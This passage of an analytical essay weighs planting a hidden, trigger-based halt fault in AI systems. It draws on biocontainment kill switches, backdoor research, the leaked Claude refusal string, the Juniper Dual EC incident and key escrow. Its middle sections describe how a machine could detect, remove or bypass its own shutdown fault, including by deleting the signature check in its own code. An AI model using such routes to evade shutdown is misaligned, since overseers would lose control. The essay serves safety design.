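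Rottinghaus and colleagues therefore moved a gene that the bacterium needs to live onto the same loop of DNA as the guide molecules, so a cell that lost the loop would die. Their switch still worked after 28 days, or 224 generations. *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut* describes another design that penalises loss, using a toxin and its antidote. That design kept escape below the recommended limit for two weeks, although the DNA that carried it became much less stable on day 18.

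Spare copies of a switch protect it less than they would if they failed independently. In *Biocontainment efficacy redefined*, Bisson (2025) discusses tests of a yeast kill switch by Lamb and colleagues. Yeast with several copies escaped less often than yeast with one, but in some cases a mutation broke one copy and the cell's repair machinery copied the broken version over a working one. An industrial strain escaped more often than a laboratory strain. Lamb and colleagues also question the escape-rate limit of 1 in 100 million, because the measured rate depends on how long researchers wait for escaped cells to appear. Bisson thinks an escape rate of zero may be impossible to achieve or guarantee.

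### How far retraining resembles evolution

In a trained model with a planted fault, as in these microbes, the safeguard does nothing useful from day to day, so ordinary success does not depend on keeping it. The remedy of tying a safeguard to something useful also has a parallel in models. The backdoor that Cui and colleagues designed lasted because training on ordinary tasks tended to reinforce it.

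But backdoors usually fade because developers retraining a single set of weights may overwrite the fault by accident, not because versions without the fault outgrow the others, as in natural selection. The results for reinforcement learning support this distinction. It strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so it should have removed the backdoors if they had reduced the reward. Zhan and colleagues found that it mostly left them alone and in one case doubled the success rate, from 6 to 12 per cent. A fault that never activates during training doesn't affect the model's performance there, so there is no reason for training to select against it.

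That would change if the fault sometimes triggered by mistake. A model that halted in the middle of a training task would lose the reward for finishing it, so training would push it to stop halting. A drill could have the same effect if developers ran it during training and counted the halt as a failure. False triggers therefore threaten the fault itself as well as annoying users, much as a leaky toxin threatens a genetic switch.

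Selection in the full sense becomes possible once many copies exist and people, or the machines themselves, choose which to keep. Suppose different users have retrained 10,000 copies of a model and the fault has disappeared from 1 per cent of them. A trigger that reached every copy would leave 100 running. Anyone who wanted a working model would then copy one of those, and its descendants would all lack the fault, so the trigger might not work again.

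On present evidence, 1 per cent is optimistic. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhan and colleagues tested failed to respond to the trigger 80 per cent of the time, and even the backdoor designed to last failed 24 per cent of the time after both stages of training. The best version of the bacterial switch failed in fewer than 1 cell in 400 million. The comparison is rough, because one figure is a share of test situations for a single model and the other is a share of cells, and Zhan and colleagues were not trying to build a safety device. But biologists reached their figure only after finding out which parts broke and adding spares for them. Engineers could do the same for a planted fault only in a machine they could inspect well enough to see why the trigger had failed.

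## Whether the fault can be hidden or locked

If engineers can read a machine well enough to see why its planted fault failed, anyone else with the same access can too, whether that is a rival company, a thief who has copied the weights, or the machine itself. A model does not normally examine its own weights while it runs, but an agent that could reach its developer's files might open the weights and study them with the engineers' analysis tools.

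Engineers can hide the fault so that nobody else finds it, or lock it so that nobody else can use it. Hiding it works only while nobody looks in the right place, whereas a good lock works even when everyone can see it.

### Hiding the fault from people who can only send inputs

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple backdoor in which the model checks the least significant digits of its input for a password. If the password is there, the model gives whatever answer the password's owner wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Someone who can only send inputs is very unlikely to hit on the password, but anyone who reads the code can see both the check and the password, and can use the backdoor immediately.

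*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) replaces the password with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. In the paper's example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. A valid signature overrides the model's normal decision, so the company can sell approvals by telling customers which minor details to change.

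Goldwasser and colleagues prove that someone can add such a backdoor to any model. Call the honest model h and the backdoored one h′, and let A be any efficient algorithm that tries to tell them apart. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference

P(A reports a backdoor in h′) − P(A reports a backdoor in h)

is always negligibly close to zero. Here A may send the model as many inputs as it has time for, but may not look inside. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

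This theorem does not cover people who can read the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the check from them. But those readers would find only the public key, so they still could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor, even after watching the company use it many times.

### Hiding the fault from people who can read the weights

A much stronger kind of undetectability holds even when an inspector can examine the complete model, including its weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a fault can be hidden this well in some networks with a single hidden layer. In one type, each hidden unit applies a cosine wave to its input, and the trainer chooses the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. A dishonest company can train the output layer honestly but draw the random weights from a rigged source, so that adding a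 secret key to any input flips the sign of every wave and reverses the model's answer.

Distinguishing the rigged numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible. A second construction, for another type of one-layer network, relies on the difficulty of a different problem, Sparse PCA, which means detecting a little extra variation in random data along an unknown direction that affects only a few of many coordinates.

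The cosine backdoor would make a poor safety device even in a network that needed one. Its key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find the key by subtracting one version from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

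Other researchers have extended these guarantees to larger networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint pattern to the last layers of a trained image classifier and cover it with random noise. If Sparse PCA is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish the result from the same classifier with noise alone. The trigger worked more than 93 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. However, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Someone with the original weights could also see that they had changed, but not whether the change was more than noise.

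Bogdanov and colleagues guarantee that a backdoor in certain deep networks stays hidden even from an algorithm with unlimited computing power. The first layer of these networks is random and stays fixed during training. Even without a backdoor, such networks have pairs of very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, but nobody can find these pairs efficiently. The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and construct a very different one that produces nearly the same output, and it leaves the distribution of possible weights almost unchanged.

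This kind of weakness is attractive because someone inspecting the network would find almost nothing, but it can't shut the network down by itself. A key holder might use it to disguise a shutdown command as something else, and the network would still have to obey the undisguised command.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove the most general result. They use obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. They show that if developers obfuscate every network before release, using a method that meets a standard called indistinguishability obfuscation, a dishonest developer could include a backdoor that nobody could efficiently detect from the weights, or copy after seeing it used. With a further assumption, Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models. They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and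 colleagues say the necessary obfuscation is still far from practical.

### Why hiding conflicts with inspection

Suppose engineers had an efficient method that reliably detected a hidden halt in any machine of a certain type. It would report a fault in almost every machine that had one and in almost no others, so the difference in the definition above would be close to 1. A fault is undetectable only if that difference is close to 0 for every efficient method. A type of machine therefore cannot have both an undetectable fault and an efficient, reliable inspection method.

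The known constructions fit this pattern. The one by Kalavasis and colleagues requires a deliberately unreadable network, and the others hide the fault among random numbers or noise. A machine whose engineers could explain every part would have few places to hide a fault, and the engineers would have reason to question any block of numbers they could not explain.

The best reply is that the engineers know more than anyone else inspecting the machine, because they planted the fault. They could build a readable machine, check it thoroughly, lock the readable version away and run only an obfuscated copy. Software companies do something similar when they keep their source code private and sell a compiled program.

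Christiano, Hilton and colleagues provide some support for this reply in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They study a defender who sees the model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. They prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do this for every circuit of reasonable size. But they note that a defender with the key used to build the backdoor could do so easily. Inspection could therefore, in principle, be limited to people who hold that key.

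Even if obfuscation became practical, engineers who relied on private inspection would give up much of their ability to inspect the running machine in order to protect a backup. They could not follow its internal activity, which would make it harder to notice that it had become dangerous. If the machine continued to learn, the readable version would no longer describe it. Independent auditors could not check the machine unless the engineers showed them the readable version, and anyone who stole that version would learn the fault too.

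Engineers who simply trained the fault into a model would not have even this protection. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors whose trigger is a rule, such as a style of writing or a pattern of words, that the model learns from labelled examples. He proves that someone with the weights and as many labelled examples as the trainer used can reconstruct the rule, because they can repeat the training on their own examples.

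Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the text, the backdoor and the defender's reconstruction became more reliable at the same rate. When Kaneko spread out the secret to make the rule very hard to learn, neither the trainer nor the defender did better than chance.

The theorem assumes that the defender can get labelled examples of the trigger. If nobody had ever used an emergency trigger, the machine's records would contain no examples of it, but each drill or real emergency would add some. The trigger's secrecy would therefore depend on how few examples existed.

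### Whether the machine could find the fault

For some networks, the theorems confirm Chen's claim that a model could not detect its own backdoor, but nobody has proved it for a backdoor that a developer could feasibly train into a language model today.

Models can also describe some of what they learned in training without reading their weights. In *Tell me about yourself*, a 2025 paper, Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples that showed a behaviour, such as taking financial risks or writing insecure code, but never described it. When asked about themselves, the models often described the behaviour correctly. Some could also report that they had a backdoor even when its trigger was absent, though by default they could not state the trigger.

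Later in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models notice changes to their internal activity. He inserted a pattern representing a concept and asked the model whether it detected anything unusual. The best models noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. A fault that stays inactive until it is triggered produces less activity to notice. But a machine would need to detect the fault only once, and these models did not have the tools that engineers use.

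A machine might instead recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano and colleagues describe how a decision tree, a program that reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, could do this. If all inputs are equally likely, an input that needs 30 questions follows a path taken by only about one in a billion, so the program can treat it as suspicious. The more readable a machine is, the more easily it could detect such rare paths. But Christiano and colleagues assume that the trigger is picked at random, because hiding a backdoor would be too easy if the person planting it could choose the trigger, as someone planting a safety fault can.

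### Removing the fault without finding it

A machine might be able to remove the fault without ever finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They give the example of a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers but is wrong for some inputs. Suppose it works with the numbers 0 to 99, going back to 0 after 99, and has a backdoor that activates when someone asks for 37 + 25. Instead of asking directly, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks three other questions:

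- 37 + 60 = 97
- 25 − 60 = 65 (because −35 becomes 65)
- 97 + 65 = 62 (because 162 becomes 62)

The answer is correct, and the program never received the input that activates the backdoor. The user can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer, in case the program also answers one of the new questions incorrectly.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that methods of this kind work for several classes of problem, including those whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula. Most tasks people give language models lack this structure. A machine could use a cruder method, such as paraphrasing every message before acting on it. That would remove a trigger that is one exact string, but probably not one that depends on the message's meaning.

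Experiments on language models suggest a more practical method. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, started with models that contained a backdoor whose trigger the defender did not know. They planted a second, "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. In one test, a Llama model given the unknown trigger answered 84 per cent of harmful requests. After the researchers removed the dummy backdoor, the model answered 1 per cent. By comparison, training the model to refuse harmful requests reduced the rate only to 58 per cent.

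The method worked because backdoors that cause the same behaviour change the model's internal activity in similar ways. The defender therefore has to know what kind of behaviour to look for, and Iwahana and colleagues found that a dummy designed for a different behaviour was much less effective. This requirement would usually protect an attacker's backdoor, but it gives little protection to a shutdown fault, because a machine that suspected its makers of planting a weakness could easily guess that the weakness would make it stop.

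In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for a planted weakness. They planted eight backdoors in language models, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In one model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. But two backdoors that made the model produce a fixed sentence largely survived the removal of the others. A shutdown command is also a fixed output, so it might be similarly durable.

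That durability may not help if the machine guesses the command. In another test by Iwahana and colleagues, both the dummy and the unknown backdoor made the model begin its answer with the same fixed insult, and removing the dummy reduced the unknown trigger's success rate from 100 to 1.5 per cent. A machine could use this method only if it could retrain itself, and nobody has tried the method on a backdoor that triggers a halt.

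If the trigger leaks, the fault should be even easier to remove, because anyone who knows the trigger can add it to any number of prompts and observe its effect. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) studies how to edit a model's weights when the trigger is known, so that the model responds as if the trigger were absent.

### A halt that requires a signature

A lock avoids many of these problems because it does not depend on secrecy about the fault. The engineers give the machine a public key and keep the matching secret key somewhere else. To stop a machine called Harbour-3, the key holder signs a message such as:

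- Machine: Harbour-3
- Date: 7 October 2026, 14:05
- Number: 212
- Command: halt

The machine halts only if:

1. the signature matches the message and the public key
2. the message names Harbour-3
3. the date is no more than five minutes old
4. the number is higher than any it has already accepted.

Changing a single character makes the signature invalid, so an attacker cannot redirect the message to another machine or give it a new date.

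Guessing a signature is hopeless. At a security level of 128 bits, the best known attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, or 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. At 10<sup>18</sup> guesses a second, this would take

3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> / 10<sup>18</sup> = 3.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> seconds,

which is about 10<sup>13</sup> years, or several hundred times the age of the universe. It also means that ordinary text has essentially no chance of halting the machine by accident.

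The lock also makes drills safer, because seeing a signed message from a drill doesn't help anyone produce another signed message. Because the message names one machine, the key holder can post it publicly without halting every well-behaved copy that reads it. This works only if each copy has its own name. A machine that copied itself would probably copy its name too, so the message might halt both the original and the escaped copy.

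Signatures do not protect against a stolen key, because a thief's messages would be as valid as the owner's. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the key on a separate device or splitting it among several holders.

They also have to prevent replay, in which someone records a genuine halt message and sends it again after the machine has restarted. The date stops this once the message is more than five minutes old, and the number stops it immediately. Both protections depend on parts of the machine that could fail or that it could control. If it can set its own clock, it can make every halt message look out of date. If its operators restore it from a backup, it may lose its record of which numbers it has accepted. Many ordinary systems solve these problems by issuing a fresh random number for the key holder to sign, but a machine could avoid being halted by not issuing one.

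Engineers could put the check in ordinary code or in the network itself. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that some signature checks fit into a neural network only four layers deep. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built a lock into a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. Even someone with full access to the weights cannot trigger the backdoor without the secret. Draguns and colleagues concede that a person who reads the weights might be able to detect the backdoor, but this matters little for a lock.

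More importantly, someone without the key cannot test the halt. An outside auditor would need a signed message from the key holder to confirm that the machine stopped, and would have to trust that the halt worked in conditions the audit did not cover.

### What a lock does not protect

Once the halt has a good lock, engineers have little reason to keep it secret. They can document the check, publish the public key and let auditors read the code. But a documented mechanism that stops the machine on an authorised command is very close to a declared off switch. The main difference is that a check inside the weights travels with every copy of the model.

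The lock also does not stop a machine from removing the fault. In the scheduling program, a machine that could edit its own code would only have to delete the line that checks the signature, or change it so that it always reports an invalid one. It would not need the secret key, so the 10<sup>13</sup> years would be irrelevant. AI systems have been finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software since at least 2024 and have become much better at it, so engineers should not expect a capable machine to overlook a documented stop function in its own code.

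Goldwasser and colleagues prove in their 2022 paper that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. This would stop a backdoor from fading. But the developers could no longer improve the machine by ordinary training, and a machine with access to its own weights could still change them directly.

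Obfuscation might protect the check better, by mixing it so thoroughly with the rest of the program that removing it would break the machine. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that this might make a backdoor harder to remove. If it worked, the fault would be both hidden and locked, but the engineers would again be running a machine they could not read.

Engineers could put the check where the machine cannot edit it, such as in a chip or in software that only a separate system can change. This is the most practical option, but the protection then comes from limiting the machine's access. A declared off switch behind the same barrier would be equally hard to remove, and engineers could test it openly. If the machine broke through the barrier, it could remove either one.

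## What outsiders have done with built-in weaknesses

A barrier around a halt mechanism has to keep out people as well as the machine. Critics of planted weaknesses argue that an adversary will eventually use any fault the makers can use. The adversary might want to stop a competitor's system, switch off a machine that guards something valuable, or disable the halt in a machine they have stolen.

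No developer has publicly reported planting a shutdown fault in a powerful AI system, so nobody knows how often outsiders would exploit one. But engineers have built deliberate openings into encryption, firewalls and telephone switches, and one AI company published text that stopped its own models.

### A test string that stopped Claude

Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers this text, a special string that produces a refusal, so that they could test their software without having to write a forbidden request. Since the release of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, separate programs called classifiers have scanned the models' replies as they appear, and can cut one off partway if it seems to violate Anthropic's policies. When this happened, the application using the model received a stop code and a partial reply with no explanation, and developers needed to check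 that their software could handle it.

Anyone could read the page, so outsiders didn't need to steal the string. The blogger Aphyr, who was receiving a lot of spam written by language models, added it to every page of a personal website to keep Claude out. Claude would then end any conversation in which it read one of those pages. The method was unreliable at first because Claude often read a stored copy from before the change.

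Other people used the string to cause trouble. *The Refusal String Attack*, a post from March 2026 written in the voice of an AI agent, says someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page. After that, each scheduled session that fetched the page stopped. The culprit needed no technical access, since anyone with a Wikipedia account can edit a talk page.

A more determined attacker could have done greater damage. Nick Frichette, in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, points out that many applications save a conversation and send all of it back to the model with each new message. A single copy of the string in the saved text could block every later reply until someone deleted it. Lukasz Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, considers a company that uses Claude to assess documents. A document with the string in its footer would stop the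 model before it ran any checks. The stop could look like a normal completion in the records, and careless software might then treat the document as having passed.

Olejnik's example involves a machine that is dangerous to stop. If an AI system that monitors other AI systems contained a planted weakness, someone who stole the trigger could halt it and then misuse the systems it monitored.

Frichette and Olejnik both advise developers to filter the string out of incoming text before the model receives it. Someone running a dangerous agent could do this as easily as an honest developer. Developers could also work around a refusal by retrying the request on a fallback model, as a later version of Anthropic's page explains. This is sensible for a customer service tool but would defeat the purpose of an emergency stop.

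By May 2026, according to Frichette, Anthropic had changed its systems so that the string no longer worked. It could do this because it controls the service through which customers reach its models. A company that had trained a trigger into a model's weights could not remove it from copies other people had made.

The episode suggests what might happen after a trigger leaks. It provides little evidence about whether a company could keep one secret, because Anthropic published this string on purpose. Using the string took almost no skill, and it stopped useful agents as readily as harmful ones, much like the stop signals in KillBench. A signed halt command that named one machine would have prevented these uses.

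### How an intruder took over a suspected backdoor

An outsider who cannot use a built-in weakness may be able to replace it with one they can use. The best-documented example involves firewalls from Juniper Networks, an American manufacturer of network equipment. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs what happened, and a later version of the paper, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), draws lessons for people who design restricted access.

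Juniper's devices encrypted traffic between offices. Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the secret keys. In 2008 Juniper began using a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and NIST had adopted as a standard.

The generator uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point, but nobody knows a feasible way to work backwards and find the number. The generator starts each step with a secret number s and does two calculations:

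- It multiplies Q by s and releases most of the result as random output.
- It multiplies P by s and uses the result as its next secret number.

(Strictly, it uses only one coordinate of each point.) An eavesdropper who sees the output learns sQ but not s, so they cannot calculate sP. But suppose the eavesdropper knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP.

Multiplying the output by d therefore gives the next secret number, which lets the eavesdropper predict everything the generator produces afterwards. Juniper's devices revealed 30 of the 32 bytes needed for this calculation. The eavesdropper only had to guess the other two, which have 65,536 possible values.

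In effect, Q is a lock and d is its key, and whoever chooses Q can arrange to know d. Two Microsoft cryptographers described this danger in 2007. In 2013, a *New York Times* article based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strongly implied that the NSA had designed the generator to allow this attack. NIST then withdrew its recommendation.

Juniper replied that its devices were safe because it had generated its own Q and passed the output through a second generator. But Checkoway and colleagues found that, because of a programming error, the second generator never ran in the default configuration. Juniper has never explained how it chose Q, and outsiders do not know whether anyone had the matching d, so the original design was only a suspected backdoor.

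In 2012 an intruder with access to Juniper's source code replaced Q with a different value. The only other change was to the expected answer in a self-test, which would otherwise have failed. From then on, anyone with the original key could no longer use it, and the intruder presumably had the new one. Juniper distributed the altered software for more than three years before finding the change in a code review in December 2015. To confirm that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought one of Juniper's devices, installed their own Q and decrypted the connections they recorded.

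The intruder could replace the constant without solving the mathematical problem that protected d or building a backdoor from scratch, which would usually take extensive changes that a reviewer might notice. The altered generator's output looked as random as before, so testing it could not have revealed the new constant. Checkoway and colleagues conclude that anyone proposing a new system of restricted access should have to show that an intruder could not subvert it in the same way.

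A planted weakness with a signature lock would have a similar constant, the public key the machine uses to check halt commands. An attacker who replaced that key could halt the machine at will, and the machine would reject commands from the real key holder. Engineers could discover the replacement by running a drill, because the machine would no longer stop for them. A careful attacker would therefore leave the original key in place and add a second one.

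To find a second key, engineers would have to compare the running machine with a trusted copy. This is straightforward if the check is a few lines of ordinary code that never change. If the check is in a network's weights, engineers might not know whether a change to it came from tampering or from training.

The theft of a halt key would probably be discovered sooner than the theft at Juniper was, but only after the thief had used the key. The intruder at Juniper could read other people's traffic without disturbing it, whereas people notice when a machine stops without warning. The machine's owners could then replace the key, so a thief might save it for a single attack on many machines at once, when stopping them would do the most harm.

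### The dispute over government access

Governments have asked for restricted access to other people's systems for decades. In 1993 the NSA introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted communications but kept a copy of each encryption key that the US government could unlock, an arrangement called key escrow. The NSA calls this kind of access "nobody but us", meaning that a system is secure against everyone except the holders of its special key.

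The US government abandoned key escrow in 2000 under pressure from industry and some allies. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) recall in *Keys under doormats* that every openly proposed escrow scheme they knew of in the 1990s had major flaws that an attacker could exploit. But governments never imposed escrow widely, so its history doesn't show how often outsiders would have broken in.

Abelson and colleagues, a group of 15 computer scientists and security experts, were responding to a new round of the same dispute. Police and politicians in the United States and Britain wanted "exceptional access", a guaranteed way for the authorities to read encrypted data. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said he wanted a "front door" governed by law and court orders. He argued that companies could handle the security risks better by designing the access in from the start than by improvising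 when the police arrived.

The experts' main technical objection was that exceptional access would undo one of the best protections against theft. Many modern systems create a new key for each conversation and delete it right after, so a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Escrow requires someone to keep a key that opens all the messages. A planted weakness does not have this problem, because a thief can stop machines only after stealing the halt key.

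Their warning about complexity applies more directly. Every new feature can interact with the rest of a system in ways its designers did not foresee, and features meant for secret use are especially hard to test. A planted weakness that engineers hide from most of their colleagues would get less testing than one they document.

Abelson and colleagues also worry that such a powerful key would attract attackers. The usual protections, such as splitting the key among several holders, were impractical because the police wanted access so quickly. People trying to stop a dangerous machine may need to act even faster. But a machine's developers might need only one set of key holders, while exceptional access would have to serve thousands of police agencies in many countries.

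Telephone switches have an interface that lets police listen to calls when they have legal authority. In a clear case of abuse, unknown people used this interface without permission for ten months in 2004 and 2005, in a switch owned by Vodafone Greece. They listened to the calls of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister.

A more recent American case is often described in similar terms, but the official account is more limited. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers stole call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by court-ordered police requests. TechRadar's *FBI confirms Chinese hackers accessed US government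 official devices, networks* reported this as the infiltration of a US wiretap system, but the joint statement does not mention such a system or explain how the hackers got in.

The hackers behind the American intrusions may not have been looking mainly for wiretaps. Fortune (2024) reported that US officials thought their broader aim was to gain wide access to Americans' information. A CISA alert (2025) links the same activity to a campaign for long-term access to critical infrastructure on several continents. The Greek case is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders will enter a system through a built-in opening.

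They do show that records connected with restricted access are worth stealing. Abelson and colleagues mention an earlier case in which Chinese agents broke into a Google database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of their own people the US authorities were watching. For a planted weakness, such records would include the trigger, drill results and notes on repairing the fault after retraining. Engineers would need these records to maintain the fault, and a thief who took them would not need to examine the machine.

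### Weaknesses that attackers are meant to find

Engineers can sometimes benefit from an attacker's search for weaknesses. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), Shan, Wenger and colleagues planted weaknesses called trapdoors in image classifiers for attackers to find.

An attacker usually makes an adversarial example by running a program that searches for a small change to a picture that will make the classifier mislabel it. Shan and colleagues planted each trapdoor much as an attacker plants a backdoor, with a faint pattern as the trigger and the label they wanted to protect as the output. The trapdoor made that label easier to reach than any of the classifier's natural flaws did, so the attacker's program tended to find a change resembling the pattern.

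The defenders recorded the average internal activity S that the pattern produced. For each new image x, they then compared S with the image's own internal activity g(x), and raised an alarm if

cos(g(x), S) > φ,

where the cosine measures how closely the two match and φ is a threshold the defenders choose.

Shan and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and faces, using six standard attacks. It detected more than 94 per cent of the attacks, with false alarms on 5 per cent of normal images, and the trapdoors barely affected normal accuracy. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) and *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describe how other researchers later broke part of the defence.

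A false alarm rate of 5 per cent may be tolerable if an alarm only prompts someone to take a second look, but it would be far too high if an alarm shut the machine down. Engineers might instead use a trapdoor as a decoy beside a real planted weakness. An intruder searching for ways to stop the machine might find the decoy first, and the engineers would learn about the search before the intruder reached the real weakness.

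The decoy would need its own secret, though. Shan and colleagues assumed that attackers could read the whole classifier but not the detector. If the detector leaked, they planned to replace both the detector and the trapdoor. For a planted weakness, that plan would work only on machines the engineers could still update.

### How often restricted access fails

People who favour restricted access can reply that a list of disasters does not show how often such systems fail. Abelson and colleagues say that attackers have exploited weaknesses related to wiretap requirements in a "small but troubling number of cases". They also note that many companies already keep spare keys to their employees' encrypted devices, apparently considering the risk acceptable. Even the Juniper case partly supports restricted access, because as far as anyone has publicly shown, Dual_EC_DRBG is secure against people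 who do not know d.

Software updates are perhaps the defenders' best example. A device accepts an update if it carries a valid signature from the manufacturer, so a thief with the signing key could install almost anything on many devices. Manufacturers accept this risk because leaving known flaws unrepaired would be worse, and updates mostly arrive without incident. But Abelson and colleagues point out that Stuxnet and Duqu 2, two well-known malware programs, relied on signing keys issued to legitimate companies.

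Publicised failures are a biased sample because built-in weaknesses that outsiders never exploit don't make the news. Suppose 1,000 organisations keep a restricted way into their systems, outsiders exploit 20 of them, and the press reports 15. A collection of the published cases would contain 15 failures and no successes, although the true failure rate was 2 per cent.

Secrecy biases the count the other way. Juniper's firewalls could have appeared on a list of secure systems for three years, and the Greek telephone network for ten months, while their compromises went undetected. Successful intruders and the companies they embarrass both have strong reasons to stay quiet. The defenders therefore cannot treat the absence of a reported failure as a success.

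Abelson and colleagues report that when the NSA examined telephone switches built to comply with wiretap requirements, it found security problems in every switch submitted for testing. The result is more informative than another scandal because nobody selected these switches for having already failed, which makes them the nearest thing to an unbiased sample. But it does not show that anyone successfully attacked the switches, or how many problems they would have had without the wiretap feature. It also gives some support to Comey's argument, since testing can find such problems before criminals do.

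To measure a failure rate, researchers would need to list systems with built-in weaknesses before anyone knew which had failed. They would have to agree on what counted as a failure, follow every system for the same length of time, and compare them with similar systems that had no such weakness. Companies would also have to report intrusions they would rather conceal.

Even then, some failures would escape notice, but researchers could estimate how many. Suppose two teams independently search 100 systems for signs of past intrusion. The first team finds 10, the second finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, which suggests that it detects about 40 per cent of intrusions. Its 8 discoveries then imply a total of about

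8 / 0.4 = 20.

The teams found 14 different intrusions between them, so they probably missed about 6. They would have missed more if some intruders had hidden so well that neither team was likely to find them.

A short record without failures would prove little. If 50 systems ran for four years each and nobody broke into any of them, researchers could be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly failure rate was below about 1.5 per cent. At that rate, a system would have a 14 per cent chance of failing within ten years.

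Engineers could get more relevant evidence for AI systems by inviting attacks on test machines. Some machines might have a planted weakness, and others a declared off switch protected by the same barrier. Outside teams would try to halt the machines without permission or stop the rightful key holder from halting them. Some teams could only send inputs, while others would also have the weights or the developers' source code. Comparing the two groups of machines would show how much of the risk came from the planted weakness and how much any stop mechanism would have carried.

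## Who holds the trigger, and why others would trust them

Even if no one could steal the trigger, people who relied on the machine would still have to trust the trigger's rightful holders. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations, and the system's developer holds the trigger. The developer might abuse it, for example by threatening to halt the system during a price dispute. It might also lose the trigger or give in to a government that demanded it. Or it might have built something different from what it described, such as a system with a second, undisclosed trigger.

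A remedy for one of these worries may not address the others. A contract can set penalties for abuse, but it won't help a developer resist a government. Splitting the trigger among several holders makes both abuse and coercion harder, but the hospital still can't tell whether a second trigger exists.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic account of the verification problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described how to put a backdoor in a program without leaving a trace in its source code.

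Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. The compiler is itself a program, so programmers use the existing version to translate the source code of the next one. Thompson's method has three steps:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that whenever it translates the login program, it adds code that accepts a password the attacker knows.
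2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it puts both changes into the result.
3. Translate this source code once, install the resulting compiler, and delete both changes from the source code.

Anyone who now reads the source code of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. But the installed compiler still adds the backdoor whenever it compiles the login program, and both changes whenever it compiles a new compiler. Thompson concluded: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that an attacker could hide the same trick at a lower level, even in a processor's built-in instructions, where it would be harder to find.

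Much of this argument would not apply to a fully inspectable machine. The trick fools people who read source code and assume that the machine code matches it, but the machine's engineers can examine what actually runs. They could also use a test developed by the computer scientist David Wheeler. A second, independent compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program compiles the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, and compiling the same source always gives the same result, the final program should match the suspect compiler exactly. To pass the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way.

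In a trained network, the weights correspond to the machine code, and the training data and procedure to the source code. Reading the data would not rule out a planted fault, because the developer could have trained on examples that planted one and then deleted them from the records. Repeating the training to compare the results would take about as much computation as the original, and small differences in how computers schedule the arithmetic often change the weights. Users would therefore have to rely on someone reading the weights, which nobody can yet do well enough in a large model.

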